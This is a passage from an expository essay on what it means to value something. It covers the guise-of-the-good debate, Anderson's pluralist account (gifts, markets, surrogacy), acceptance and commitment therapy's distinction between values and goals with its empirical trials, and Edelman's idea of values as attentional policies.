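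Velleman's example of despair is closer to ordinary life. After a profound disappointment, a man stays at home with the shades drawn and smashes some crockery. He isn't trying to feel better, because that seems as ludicrous to him as everything else, and if smashing things struck him as good for a person in his state, he would deliberately not do it. Defenders can reply, as Tenenbaum does about a jealous lover who destroys a photograph, that the breaking itself can look good even though there may be nothing good about the broken pieces. They would have to add that the man rejects this appearance even as he acts on it. The description doesn't rule that out, but the only support for it is the thesis that every desire involves valuing.

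Kirwin (2023), in *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action*, concedes more. A person can make a malicious remark knowing that it won't improve anything, even when she isn't too emotional to stop herself. Kirwin accepts that a theory of action must allow for this, but still finds something deeply true in the thesis.

In *Reasons without Rationalism*, Kieran Setiya denies that people act under the guise of the good, and he rejects the idea that intentional action requires any favourable view. Tenenbaum sets out a later argument of Setiya's. If acting intentionally means knowing what one is doing and why, the "why" refers to the reason that explains the action. Everyone agrees that bad reasons can explain what people do, so a person could know her reason for acting and know that it is bad. Tenenbaum answers that other people can explain my action by a reason they know to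 be bad, but it doesn't follow that I can decide to act on a reason I regard as bad. Similarly, I can't coherently say that a belief I hold now is false, though someone else can. This reply again relies on the parallel with belief, which Velleman disputes.

Setiya has also questioned whether seeing an action as good would make it intelligible. If the man with the saucer of mud said only "It's good to have one", we still wouldn't understand why he wanted it. *Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good* replies that this objection has force only because defenders of the view have said so little about their theory of intelligibility.

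### Infants and animals

A baby wants milk long before it has any idea what is worth wanting. Velleman asks how adults could teach a child the concept of desirability except by disciplining desires the child already has. Raz replies that people need not have the concept of goodness, only a belief about their action that we can correctly describe as a belief that something about it is good. He sets animals aside because he thinks intention works very differently in creatures without concepts.

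The appearance version accounts better for the desires of creatures that can't reflect. Tenenbaum cites Hawkins for the suggestion that desires can represent value without using concepts, much as an animal can see a colour it has no word for, and Shaw's appeal to biological function would also cover such creatures. But if a hungry kitten's desire satisfies the thesis, then seeing something as good in this sense is much less than valuing it, on any account of valuing that philosophers have offered. So the most defensible form of the thesis still leaves the difference between desiring and valuing unexplained.

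### The squash player again

If this weak form is true, Watson was wrong to say that the squash player sees no value at all in hitting his opponent. Tenenbaum would say that hitting him appears good to the player, who knows it isn't, just as someone who has measured the two lines of the Müller-Lyer illusion still sees one as longer. Watson can accept this and keep most of his theory. The urge still differs from the player's values, but the difference has to lie in how good the thing appears, whether the appearance stands up to reflection, or whether he endorses it.

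How good something looks to a person can't by itself separate valuing from desiring. Late in a humiliating match, hitting his opponent may look better to a player than anything else in the world, while their long friendship hardly crosses his mind. Whether an attitude survives reflection is a more promising test. But the player may think things over in the changing room and still want to hit him, just as the lines in an optical illusion go on looking unequal after we learn that they are equal. This lasting urge is little evidence that he values hitting him. A lasting belief that there was some reason to do it would be better evidence.

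The term "endorsement" also needs careful reading, because Tenenbaum treats an intentional action as an endorsement of the appearance behind it, even when the person believes that another option is better. A student who watches a whole season of a series when she should be revising has irrationally accepted an appearance she had reason to discount. If the squash player lost control and hit his opponent with his racquet, he would have endorsed doing so in this sense, but we would not conclude that he valued it.

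An interviewer could not rely on Anscombe's question to find out what the player values. The player could easily answer that hitting his opponent would wipe the smile off the man's face. That explains the desire, and if the thesis is true, every desire has some explanation of this kind. The instrumental test might not exclude the urge either. Even if the player could calm down another way, he might still want to hit his opponent because he wants the man hurt, not just to feel calm himself.

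It helps to ask whether the squash player thinks, the next morning, that the satisfaction of hitting his opponent would have been worth anything. If Watson is right about him, he would say it would have been worth nothing. The woman who played cards until four would say that the fun was worth something, even though she should have gone to bed.

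## Valuing as love, respect, admiration and use

Watson explains valuing as a judgement, Lewis as a second-order desire, and defenders of the guise of the good as an appearance of goodness. Elizabeth Anderson argues instead that there are many ways to value something. Parents love their children, concertgoers admire a violinist and a joiner uses a chisel, and in her view these are different kinds of valuing rather than different amounts of the same attitude. Her book *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) combines a theory of what valuing is with a theory of how it makes actions rational.

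She defines valuing something as having a complex of positive attitudes towards it, "governed by distinct standards for perception, emotion, deliberation, desire, and conduct". Loving parents, for example, notice what their daughter needs and feel alarm when she hurts herself. They take her welfare seriously when they decide where to live, and they want to look after her.

Admiration has different standards from love. People admire musicians for their skill and dedication, so a listener might reasonably stop admiring a violinist who gave up practising. Parents who stopped loving their daughter for the same reason would be failing her. They may rave about her having her father's eyes, but they don't think such eyes merit praise from anyone, and their love doesn't depend on them. Goods therefore differ in how people should value them, as well as in how much. Anderson is arguing against monists,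 who hold that a single attitude, such as desire or pleasure, is the right response to everything good.

Anderson also separates valuing from judging. For her, to judge something good is to judge that it makes sense to value it, and people often fail to value what they judge good or value what they don't judge good. A woman laughs at a racist joke and then feels embarrassed because she thinks it didn't deserve laughter. Someone else can see that a joke is funny but feel too depressed to laugh. In another of Anderson's examples, Max is absorbed by his own good looks and despises his vanity. Watson's early theory would imply that Max doesn't value his looks. Anderson can say that he does, although he thinks he shouldn't.

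When people try to bring what they value into line with their judgement, they rely on what Anderson calls ideals, their conceptions of the kind of person they ought to be. Ideals give rise to second-order desires, but Anderson denies that every second-order desire expresses an ideal. Someone might want to lose her desire to linger on the telephone just because it is inconvenient. She could instead decide to have a more leisurely evening and think no worse of herself. But she might despise herself if she found that she cared more about her reputation than about standing up for her beliefs. Anderson would say that she values an efficient evening weakly and integrity strongly.

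### What an action expresses

Suppose a man wants his sick friend to recover. For Anderson, it makes sense for him to want this because it makes sense for him to care about his friend. On a common view of rational choice, by contrast, the recovery is the valuable thing, and it makes sense to visit her or send money in so far as this helps to bring it about. In a passage that Tenen quotes, Anderson writes that states of affairs are for the most part only extrinsically valuable. They matter because of the people, animals, communities and things they involve.

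On this view, an action is rational if it adequately expresses attitudes that it makes sense to have. Results still matter, since a man who sent his friend medicine without caring whether it worked would hardly express concern for her. The past also matters. If he had promised to visit her on Sunday, staying home would be a slight even if she slept all afternoon and never found out.

### A gift, a purchase and a surrogacy contract

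Anderson mentions someone who treasures an ugly, useless gift because a loved one gave it to her. In *Making Sense of Value* (1996), a review of Anderson's book, Piper cites a version in which the gift is a bracelet from a friend. Anderson says it would make sense to stop cherishing the bracelet if the two friends became enemies, and yet it would be no uglier than before. If the owner had bought it in a shop, a quarrel with the shopkeeper would not give her a reason to stop cherishing it.

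Anderson thinks market goods have their own norms. Pomona College's *Anderson's criticism of markets*, a course handout, lists five. A sale in a shop is impersonal, since buyer and seller need not know each other, and egoistic, since each looks after their own interests. The good is exclusive, so the buyer can keep the benefit to herself. The seller responds to what she wants without asking whether she has a good reason for wanting it. If she is dissatisfied, she relies on "exit" rather than "voice", meaning she goes elsewhere instead of staying to argue about how to run the shop. A friend who gives her a bracelet follows hardly any of these norms.

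Some economists have found gifts puzzling. According to an essay in the Boston Review, Waldfogel concluded that cash would usually be a better present, and that holiday giving destroys 20 percent of the value of what people spend. Gregory Mankiw's economics textbook explains the custom as signalling, in which a well-chosen present is evidence of affection that the recipient can't observe directly. We can apply the instrumental test to this explanation by imagining a woman who is already certain that her boyfriend loves her. He has nothing left to signal, but he would probably still want to give her something on her birthday, and she would mind if he forgot.

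Anderson's treatment of commercial surrogacy, in which a woman is paid to bear a child for someone else and gives up all parental rights, is more contentious. Joseph (2002), in *Reproduction*, summarises Anderson's 1990 article on the practice. Anderson argues that the contract degrades both the child and the woman, meaning that it values them in a lower way than they deserve. In her view, children should be loved rather than used for profit. Women deserve respect and consideration, but the surrogate's body is treated as a factory and she is paid not to bond with the child.

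Satz, in *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale*, asks why reproductive labour should demand a kind of respect incompatible with selling it. Other critics deny that a sale has any fixed meaning. *Book/Article Reviews* (2015), a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, draws on sociology and anthropology to argue that social convention determines whether a sale signals disrespect. Anderson can accept much of this, because she too thinks that shared norms determine what an action expresses. An action can still express disrespect when its meaning is conventional, just as people can insult each other with a swear word. But conventions change, so this defence doesn't show that paid surrogacy must always degrade the people involved.

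Feminists also disagree about surrogacy. Trespeuch (2026) reports that some want to prohibit it as a form of oppression, while others regard it as work that deserves wages and social protection. McKinnon, in *Issues in Political Theory*, describes a liberal argument that a state demeans women when it refuses to recognise their contracts, because it fails to take them seriously as independent agents. Anderson doubts that surrogates always choose so independently, and is troubled that they are often "self-effacing". The liberal argument also concerns what a law expresses, so both sides could accept Anderson's theory of action and still disagree about which law shows women more respect.

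### Why a ranking cannot record the difference

Anderson (2001), in *Unstrapping the straitjacket of 'preference'*, a comment on the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, observes that economists base their theories of how individuals behave, what makes them better off and what it is rational for them to do on preference. A woman who signs a surrogacy contract ranks signing above not signing. If preference can serve all three purposes, her ranking explains why she signed and implies that the contract benefits her and that she chose rationally.

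The same preference ranking would fit a surrogate mother who regards pregnancy as well-paid work and one who thinks so little of herself that she can't refuse. If either comes to love the child before the birth, the change can appear in her ranking only as a stronger preference for keeping the child, which a larger fee might outweigh. She could accept that fee and still feel that the money had nothing to do with what she lost.

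Two women may each refuse £200 for a bracelet, one because she expects the price to rise and the other because of who gave it to her. An economist could distinguish them by adding options, since the first woman would happily swap her bracelet for an identical one and the second would not. With enough comparisons, a ranking might predict everything that either woman would do. But it would still leave out the second woman's reason, and the economist would need some understanding of friendship to know which comparisons to add. Sen had already argued that people sometimes act from commitment, choosing an option that they don't expect to make them better off. When they do, their choices are poor evidence of their welfare.

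### Scheffler's combination

Samuel Scheffler also thinks that valuing something non-instrumentally combines several states, and "Valuing" (2010), which Tenen quotes, lists four. The person believes the thing is good or worthy. She is susceptible to a range of emotions about it, depending on the circumstances, and is disposed to experience those emotions as being appropriate. She is also disposed to treat certain considerations about it as reasons when she decides what to do. For example, someone who values a friendship thinks it worth having, worries when her friend stops calling, regards the worry as warranted, and takes his wedding into account when she books a holiday.

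Scheffler's and Anderson's accounts both imply that the retired teacher who believes in adult literacy but doesn't care about it does not value the work, because she has the belief without the emotions. The accounts differ about Max, who feels his absorption in his looks is contemptible and so lacks one of Scheffler's elements of valuing.

It is harder to say whether Huckleberry Finn values Jim. He notices when Jim is in danger and acts to protect him, which is a large part of valuing Jim in Anderson's sense, whatever Huck believes about right and wrong. On Scheffler's account, Huck values Jim only if he thinks Jim is worth caring about. Perhaps he does, and is mistaken only about whether he should help Jim escape. In that case he values Jim on both accounts.

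Rossi and colleagues hold that to value something is to have a particular sentiment towards it, not some combination of belief, desire and care. On their view, there are as many ways of valuing as there are types of sentiment. This is as pluralist as Anderson's view, but it makes valuing entirely a matter of feeling, whereas she includes standards for how people deliberate and act.

### Which attitudes, and whose norms

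Anderson needs a way to determine which attitudes belong together. Piper points out that parents who took pride in their children's achievements but felt only regret when the children were in danger would not properly value them. Pride is a favourable emotion, so a definition that required only favourable emotions would not exclude these parents. Piper concludes that we need the concept of valuing itself, or of a specific kind of valuing such as love, to pick out the right set of responses and judge whether someone's responses are adequate.

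Anderson offers this as an addition to the theory, but it risks circularity. She explains a good thing as one that people properly value, so she can't then explain valuing as the proper response to good things. Franz Brentano, whose theory she develops, held that the good is what it is correct to love. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* notes that on such a theory fear, for instance, cannot even partly consist in a belief that something is dangerous. Parental love helps Anderson because parents don't love a baby for meeting some standard, and we can recognise their love from what they notice, feel and do without deciding whether the baby merits it. Circularity is therefore a bigger problem for her account of goodness than for her account of valuing.

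Piper's main objection is to the claim that people can value something in a particular way only if their society has norms for expressing it. This is plausible for honour, since nobody can honour a guest without doing something that counts as honouring her, such as applauding. But Piper thinks honouring is more like promising than like admiring. She describes a television commercial in which a man takes a woman to a candlelit dinner and gives her what looks like a ring box, but it contains a ceramic pin of a clown's face. He may have meant that he loves the clown in her, or that they shouldn't lose their sense of humour now that they are a couple. She doesn't understand the gift, but it would be harsh to conclude that he doesn't value her.

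Anderson also says that a society without adequate norms for expressing its members' considered valuations should invent some. As Piper notes, the members must then have those valuations before the norms exist. Anderson could keep the requirement that norms exist first for honour and drop it for love without losing much.

Piper makes a similar objection to Anderson's account of when someone's values make sense. For Anderson, they make sense if other people would endorse them from a common point of view, reached by exchanging reasons as equals. Piper imagines a man who is an outsider in the culture that raised him and in the two cultures he now lives and commutes between. After repeated rejection, he values solitude, silence and confrontation with mortality. These values are coherent and his experiences explain them, but he sees no way to make them intelligible to anyone around him. This case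 is less convincing than the clown pin, because Piper describes his reasons well enough for her readers to follow them, which suggests that other people can reach something close to his point of view. An interviewer who expected only familiar ways of valuing might still misunderstand him.

A 1995 review of Anderson's book in the journal *Hypatia* raises the opposite worry, that her standards of rationality are too permissive to rule out racism as neatly as she sometimes implies. Anderson's examples of shared ideals include being "racially pure", though she adds that calling something an ideal does not necessarily mean endorsing it. People who hold this ideal may feel pride in their own group and contempt for others, and they have norms for showing both. They seem to be valuing something in her sense, so any criticism has to come from her account of justification, which requires everyone to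 accept the equal authority of others to criticise and forbids excluding anyone competent to take part. A racist would reject the first condition and dispute who is competent, so Anderson can call him irrational only by relying on an equality that he denies.

The reviewer sees some benefit in this failure because it lets the theory account for the complexity of racism. The woman who laughs at the racist joke may illustrate this, since her amusement conflicts with her judgement. It also follows that an accurate record of what people value would include some things they ought not to value.

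### Counting attitudes among the outcomes

Consequentialists, who hold that the right action is the one with the best outcome, can reply that Anderson has only given them more things to count. Hurka writes in *Value Theory* that a theory of value can cover every state of affairs, and he allows that it can be good that someone is born with a virtuous character. If so, it can presumably also be good that someone loves a friend or treats a patient with respect. Hurka thinks the dispute about what goodness is matters less than it seems, because philosophers who regard it as unanalysable usually agree that the good is what it is correct to love.

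But counting attitudes among the outcomes to be promoted changes how they guide action. Suppose a man promised a dying friend that he would tend her grave, but could instead spend the time persuading five strangers to tend the graves of their own friends. If the aim is to maximise how much people honour the dead, he should abandon his friend's grave. Anderson's theory gives him a reason to refuse, since the strangers' devotion to other people can't express his devotion to her. Refusing to betray or sell someone can express respect in the same way.

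A consequentialist could answer by ranking outcomes from each person's own position, so that the man's neglect of his friend counts for more in his decision than strangers' neglect of their friends. The two theories might then recommend the same actions. Piper praises Anderson's criticism of consequentialism, but she puts the word "consequentialism" in scare quotes and refers readers to her own paper, "A Distinction without a Difference".

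Anderson and the consequentialist would still explain the man's act differently. Anderson thinks it matters whether his reason for honouring his friend is that she matters. If he visited her grave to add one more instance of honouring to the world, his attitude towards her would be peculiar. The consequentialist reply therefore works better as a defence of a theory about what people should do than as an account of what valuing is.

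### Use as a way of valuing

Anderson counts use as a way of valuing. A reading guide from the University at Buffalo lists it beside respect, aesthetic admiration, friendly appreciation, romantic intimacy and loving commitment. A joiner who uses a chisel subordinates it to his own purposes. He keeps it sharp, gets annoyed when someone opens a paint tin with it, and replaces it when he finds a better one. Like love, his attitude has standards for what he notices, feels and does, and there is nothing wrong with it because a chisel warrants no more. Anderson objects that in surrogacy people apply the same attitude to women and children.

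In *Value*, Rabinowicz (2013) describes a more uniform theory, on which a thing has final value if it is fitting to favour it for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is fitting to favour it for the sake of its effects. On this theory, the attitude could be the same in both cases and only the reason for it would differ. Anderson, by contrast, thinks that the joiner's attitude to his chisel differs in kind from his love for his son.

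Emotion alone doesn't separate use from the other ways of valuing. Gerald Gaus proposed that people value something for its own sake if and only if they have a positive emotional disposition towards it. Tenen objects that people have emotions about mere tools too. Someone whose newly repaired car breaks down may scowl at it and slam the bonnet, even if the family has another car. On Tenen's account, a person values a thing for the sake of something else when she is prone to want it to contribute to that other thing, and to treat this desire as a reason to buy it, protect it or respond to it similarly. A window shopper may want to wear an expensive dress without thinking she has any reason to buy it, in which case she doesn't yet value it for that use.

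This means the instrumental test can exclude something a person values and admit something she only desires. If someone promised the joiner that his shelves would be built without him, he might lose interest in the chisel. The chisel would then fail the test, even though he valued it as a tool, which Anderson counts as one way of valuing. The window shopper might go on longing for the dress whatever else she was promised, so the dress would pass.

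The instrumental test can also miss that someone values a thing in two ways at once. Tenen describes a cyclist who values a bike because it helps her win races and also appreciates the sleek design that makes it fast. She might keep this bike even if she were guaranteed the same victories on another, but that choice would not show how much she cared about winning.

Joe Edelman, one of the designers of Moral Graph Elicitation, draws on Anderson's work. But a procedure meant to remove mere means needs a narrower idea of a value than Anderson's. She defines a person's values as all the standards the person accepts for evaluating people, actions and things, and one of her examples is that bedrooms should be cosy. Suppose a stage manager says she values punctuality because late actors delay the show. Anderson would call punctuality one of the stage manager's values because she judges actors by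 it. An interviewer using the instrumental test would set punctuality aside and ask her what she cares about in the show.

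## Values as directions in acceptance and commitment therapy

Some therapists do roughly what an interviewer does by setting punctuality aside and asking the stage manager what she cares about in the show. When a client wants a promotion or a husband, a therapist who practises acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT, pronounced as a word) treats these as goals and looks for the values they serve. Steven Hayes, Kirk Strosahl and Kelly Wilson set out the therapy in a 1999 book. Clients learn to make room for painful thoughts and feelings when avoiding them would keep them from something they care about. Reducing distress is not the main aim. For example, a client who is afraid of flying might learn to board a plane while still frightened so that she can visit her sister abroad.

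### A reward in the activity itself

Wilson and Troy DuFrene defined values in 2009 as "freely chosen, verbally constructed consequences of ongoing, dynamic, evolving patterns of activity". *Lessons Learned in Digital Health Promotion* (Criddle, Malvini and colleagues, 2025) quotes the full definition, which adds that values establish the main reward for an activity, and that this reward is intrinsic to engaging in it. "Intrinsic" here means that people do the activity for its own sake, which is roughly what Korsgaard would call "final".

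The vocabulary comes from behaviourism, in which a reinforcer is a consequence that makes a behaviour more likely to happen again. Wilson, Sandoz and colleagues point out in *The Valued Living Questionnaire* that grain keeps a pigeon pecking at a key only if it arrives soon and in a noticeable quantity. People, however, will give up fatty food for a benefit that builds up very slowly, and will avoid a restaurant because a friend got food poisoning there, even if they have never had food poisoning themselves. They even avoid sin to reach heaven, a reward nobody can have experienced beforehand. Wilson and colleagues explain this by language, which can link an action to consequences the person has never experienced. The term "verbally constructed" refers to this link.

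Avoiding sin only to reach heaven is a means to an end, though, so that example doesn't yet describe a value. Wilson and colleagues' example of a value is Viktor Frankl, who had a chance to escape from a Nazi camp in 1945. He had been running a makeshift clinic there, and on his last round a dying patient asked whether he too was getting out. Frankl told his colleague that he would stay, and then felt a peace unlike any he had known. According to Wilson and colleagues, the reward lay in acting in line with his beliefs about what it means to be a doctor and, more broadly, a person.

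### Directions and destinations

ACT clinicians often compare a value to a compass bearing. Someone walking west passes towns but never arrives at west. Wilson and colleagues apply this to education, which a person can pursue for a lifetime, unlike a degree, which she can finish. *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for Health Behavior Change* contrasts a "Friday family movie night" with investing in family life, which could also include helping with homework or going to a child's dance lessons.

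Russ Harris, who trains ACT therapists, adds that values describe how a person wants to behave. In a handout, Harris (2019) classes being kind as a value and seeking kindness from others as a goal, because the person is trying to get something from them. This makes ACT's idea of a value narrower than Anderson's. For Anderson, a mother can value her son himself, whereas an ACT therapist would record the value as being a loving parent.

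The rule that values can't be completed excludes most goals, but it admits some things that aren't values. Going to bed at ten every night and avoiding one's brother, for example, have no end point. The rule may also exclude too much. A woman who spends years trying to clear her dead father's name will be finished if she succeeds, but she may not be doing it for the sake of anything else. An ACT therapist would call this a goal and look for a value behind it, such as loyalty, but the woman might reply that she has never cared much about loyalty in general.

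### "I want to get married"

Clinicians use several questions to separate values from goals. A client who says "I want to get married" shows how they work.

The simplest way to tell a goal from a value is to ask whether a person could tick it off a list. Harris's *Values vs Goals* gives the example of getting married, which a person could tick off, perhaps several times. Being loving is different because a person can start today, whether or not they ever marry, with their friends, their dog or even their houseplants. Someone can also marry and then neglect being loving, which is bad for the marriage.

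Gifford, Hayes and Strosahl also include this question in their exercises: if no one could know of your achievements, what would you value then? If the client loses interest in a marriage that her family could never hear about, much of what she wanted may have been an end to her mother's questions. If she would still want it, other people's approval is probably not the main attraction.

The therapist can also ask what reaching the goal would let her do. Harris (2017), in *Establishing Behavioural Goals For Therapy*, has clients imagine that their difficult thoughts and feelings have lost their influence, and then asks what they would start doing and how they would treat other people. If the therapist asks the same questions about being married, the client might say she would stop working at weekends and tell someone what she was really thinking. That suggests she values being open and affectionate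 with people close to her. If she says she would finally feel safe, the therapist still has to ask what she would do if she felt safe.

Therapists also tell a story that closely resembles the instrumental test. In the Association for Contextual Behavioral Science's *ACT Book Summary*, a skier is heading down to the lodge when someone picks her up in a helicopter and flies her there. She has reached her goal, and she is furious. In their version, Gifford and colleagues add that down must matter more than up, or nobody could ski. The skier needs the lodge to aim for, but she wanted to ski there. Using the instrumental test, as in Moral Graph Elicitation, is in effect offering people the helicopter.

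The client might object to the houseplants, since she didn't say that she wanted to be a loving person in general. She wants to share her life with one man who loves her back, and Harris would class being loved as a goal because it depends on him. His distinction is useful in therapy because it gives her something she can do right away. But it seems to describe her values incompletely, because sharing a life with someone involves more than her own good conduct.

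### Following a rule for approval or for its results

The question about secrecy has a basis in the behaviourist theory of rules. Criddle and colleagues define pliance as behaviour under the control of consequences that other people deliver. In the basic case, one person sets a rule for another and rewards or punishes them depending on whether they follow it. But people can also set themselves rules and follow them for approval, as when someone goes to the gym because her friends praise her for it. Behaviour analysts contrast pliance with tracking, which is following a rule because of the results one finds it has. For example, a man might hear that exercise improves sleep, try it, sleep better and keep exercising.

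If nobody could know about their visits to the gym, the woman would probably stop and the man would carry on. So the question detects pliance but not tracking, and the man may value exercise only because it helps him sleep. To find out, we would have to ask whether he would still go if a pill gave him the same sleep. The question can also miss pliance that has become a habit of mind. Watson's example of lingering guilt about divorce may be one case, since the person would feel just as guilty if nobody knew.

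Criddle and colleagues regard pliance as incompatible with valuing. In a video for Psychwire, Harris similarly says that "Thou shall not kill" is a commandment rather than a value, though with something like caring underneath it. Mere tracking isn't valuing either. ACT theorists instead classify values as verbal statements that make some consequence more motivating than it would otherwise be.

Researchers don't always apply the clinicians' distinctions when they study this effect. Criddle and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people attended ten cycling classes and saw either a statement they had rated as motivating or an instruction such as "push through your heels". Their heart rates were higher with the motivating statement. Criddle and colleagues say the findings reflect the concept of valuing, but one of the statements was "to fit into my skinny jeans". That is a goal,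 because a person can complete it, and she may want it mainly so that other people will notice. The experiment is evidence that reminding people of a distant result can make them pedal harder, but reminders of goals could have this effect as well as reminders of values.

### Does values work add anything to goal setting?

In *Values are not just goals* (2013), Chase, Houmanfar and colleagues tested whether exploring values adds anything to setting goals. They randomly assigned psychology majors in their second year or beyond to online goal-setting training, the same training with values training added, or a waiting list. They also used anonymous university records to compare these students with majors who hadn't responded to the invitation. Over the next semester, the students who received both kinds of training significantly improved their grade averages. Goal-setting training alone had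 no effect on grades compared with either the waiting list or the non-responders.

This suggests that the values training had some effect, but no group received it without goal setting, so we can't tell whether it would have worked alone. The students who received both kinds of training also had more material to work through. Chase and colleagues say that more research is needed into why exploring values helps. The trial shows even less about whether values differ in kind from goals, since a student might get better grades simply because the training gave her more reasons to reach the goals she had set.

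*The well-being and ill-being impacts of values clarification* (Napier and Mangat, 2026) reviews 50 randomised trials with 12,634 participants, in which people selected their values, reflected on them and occasionally acted on them. Positive emotion, a sense of meaning, relationships and living by one's values improved most consistently. Anxiety, depression, self-esteem and life satisfaction were least likely to improve. The benefits were more consistent when researchers encouraged participants to act on their values or set goals that fitted them, which agrees with Chase and colleagues' result. Napier and Mangat rate most of the studies as low to moderate in quality.

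Trials of the whole therapy provide less evidence about values because they test several processes at once and often don't measure values. For chronic pain, *Do Acceptance‐ and Mindfulness‐Based Interventions Improve Psychological Flexibility* included 38 studies for the immediate effects of treatment on acceptance but only 4 for the effects on values. In *Effects of workplace acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT) programs*, Rad, Prudenzi and colleagues (2025) found that workplace programmes improved acceptance, awareness of the present moment and "defusion" (the skill of noticing a thought without taking it literally), but they do not list values among the main improvements.

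Criddle and colleagues' own trial is the most informative about the distinction between values and goals, although it found no effect on health. One group of students listened to a four-minute recording that explained the distinction, then wrote down their own values relating to their health. They received what they had written as a text message every morning for ten days. The other group heard and received health advice. Of the 252 students who completed the first survey, 107 remained in the final sample, and a technical error left 74 for the main analysis, which needed 112. Criddle and colleagues therefore treat the result on the students' most important area of health as inconclusive.

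Many of the students described behavioural goals even though the recording had just explained how values differ from goals. One wanted to get back to going to bed at ten and getting up at eight. Criddle and colleagues contrast this with another student's wish to be able to challenge herself regularly, which they consider closer to a value. An interviewer therefore can't simply ask people for their values and accept the answers. The bedtime statement also shows a weakness in the recording's explanation, because keeping a sleep schedule is a goal that no one finishes.

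### Measuring importance and success together

Wilson and colleagues designed the Valued Living Questionnaire to measure how far people live by their values. Respondents rate ten areas of life, such as family, work and spirituality, from 1 to 10 for importance. They then rate how consistently they have lived by their values in each area over the past week. Researchers multiply the two ratings for each area and average the products.

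The scores are fairly stable. Wilson and colleagues gave the questionnaire twice, one to two weeks apart, and for the 57 undergraduates whose data they kept, the agreement between the two scores was 0.75, where 1 would be perfect. The evidence that the scores measure what they should is weaker. In a second sample of 253 undergraduates, those who tended to avoid unpleasant thoughts and feelings scored lower, as the theory predicts, but the correlation was only −0.14, so avoidance accounted for about 2% of the variation. Most of these students were white women in good health, and this lack of variety may have weakened the correlations. *Validation of the Chinese version of the Valued Living Questionnaire* supports the use of a translation with psychiatric patients, but its statistical analysis favoured five response categories over ten.

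A more basic problem is that multiplying the ratings mixes how much something matters to a person with how well she is living by it. A woman who rates family 10 for importance and 4 for consistency scores 40, and so does a woman who rates it 4 for importance and 10 for consistency. The first might be miserable about neglecting her elderly parents, while the second might be content to see her cousins at Christmas. Averaging is also a problem, because a monk who rates spirituality 10 for importance and everything else 1 would get an overall score of 19 even if he rated his consistency 10 in every domain, while someone who gave every domain 7 on both scales would get 49.

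This also makes changes in the score hard to interpret. *An internet-delivered acceptance and commitment therapy program* reports a trial with students in the Middle East. Afterwards, the treated group averaged 62.31 and the control group 58.01, but the difference was not significant. Even a significant difference could have meant that the treated students had come to see more areas of life as important, without living any differently.

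Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians developed the questionnaire to start conversations, not to produce an overall score, and that respondents can easily make themselves look good. They have seen clients begin therapy with high ratings, lower them as they notice how they actually live, and raise them again as they improve. The Valuing Questionnaire, a later measure that Criddle and colleagues also used, avoids the multiplication by scoring progress towards living by one's values separately from obstacles to it. Neither questionnaire shows whether a respondent's values would pass the test set by the clinicians' own questions. A man may rate work 10 because he loves carpentry or because he dreads his father's opinion. The Personal Values Questionnaire, which Wilson and colleagues mention, is at least meant to measure how far people hold a value to gain approval or avoid something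 unpleasant.

### Reward and free choice

The questionnaire is also in tension with the definition of a value as a kind of reinforcer, which implies that something is rewarding the person for acting on it. Someone can rate education 10 for importance and 1 for consistency, and the therapist will treat education as one of her values even though she hasn't studied in years. ACT theorists can answer that the value would make studying rewarding if she did it, but until she tries, the therapist has only her word that education matters to her.

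A theory of reward also seems better at explaining why people keep doing something than what they think matters. A man may sit up every night with his sick mother and find nothing rewarding in it. Behaviourists don't equate reward with pleasure, so they can say he is rewarded by the match between his conduct and his idea of a good son. But a man who prides himself on never letting an insult pass may get the same kind of reward from a fight. If he thinks in a calm moment that his pride is stupid, Watson would deny that he values fighting. An ACT theorist could agree, but only by relying on the words "freely chosen" rather than on the theory of reward.

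Clinicians use those words in an unusual sense. Gifford and colleagues separate choices from reasoned actions with an exercise in which the client picks Coke or 7-Up and the therapist asks why. If she gives a reason, such as the taste, the therapist asks her to choose again. This is presumably meant to stop clients from treating a value as a conclusion they have to defend, since they could argue themselves out of it on a bad day.

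Many people would not describe their values as freely chosen. A daughter who moves home to look after her father may say that she had no choice. She could agree with her therapist that nobody forced her and that other people in her position stay away, and still say that she went because he is her father and needed her. If "freely chosen" means only that she isn't acting under pressure or for approval, she can choose freely and still feel bound to go. If it means that she chose without a reason, as with the soft drinks, it misdescribes her. It would also misdescribe Frankl as Wilson and colleagues present him, because his beliefs about what it means to be a doctor seem to be the kind of reason the exercise rules out. The therapy appears to need only the first meaning.

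Gifford and colleagues also teach clients that their values are "perfect", meaning that nobody can evaluate them. According to *The Complexities of “Minding the Gap”*, ACT accepts any value as long as it is important to the client. This is sensible in therapy, where a client who expects the therapist to judge her answers may give the ones she thinks he wants. It is less convincing as a claim about values, because people do evaluate their own. Anderson's Max, for example, despises his own vanity and might come to therapy because he wants to care about something else.

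## Values as policies of attention, and the test that picks them out

Joe Edelman wanted information about values that economists could use to judge whether people are better off, and that engineers could use to decide what software shows people. An ACT therapist questions one client at a time and can return to a doubtful answer the following week, but Edelman's information had to compete with records of purchases, clicks and votes. He therefore needed a precise way to describe a value and a way to check that an answer was one. His proposal, which he revised several times, was to ask people what they pay attention to when they choose, and then to ask why.

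### Focused and diffuse benefits

The idea that values are policies of attention appears in *Two Things Oft Called Values*, an early, undated draft for the online textbook Values-Based Data Science & Design. Edelman starts from policies, things a person does regularly or in a certain context without weighing the costs and benefits each time. Taking out the rubbish on Tuesdays is an ordinary policy. Looking for kind words when giving feedback is an attentional policy, because it concerns what the person looks for when deciding what to say. Nobody can follow many attentional policies at once. Someone who tries to be humble, precise, inspiring and funny in one conversation will find that they conflict. Edelman thinks this limit makes the policies informative, because praising endless compassion is much easier than making room for it.

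Not every attentional policy is a value. Edelman imagines having kept something from a friend until the secret distresses him. On Monday he tries to be honest with the friend, just to relieve that distress. He then notices that the friendship feels closer, that he can think of what to say more easily, and that his friend is unexpectedly helpful. By Tuesday he has decided to be honest in all his relationships, though not for any one reason.

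Edelman says that on Monday his honesty had a focused purpose, whereas on Tuesday its benefits were diffuse and he had stopped keeping track of them. He prefers this to the obvious description, that honesty was an instrumental value on Monday and an intrinsic one on Tuesday, because he doubts that anyone can systematically separate the two kinds of value.

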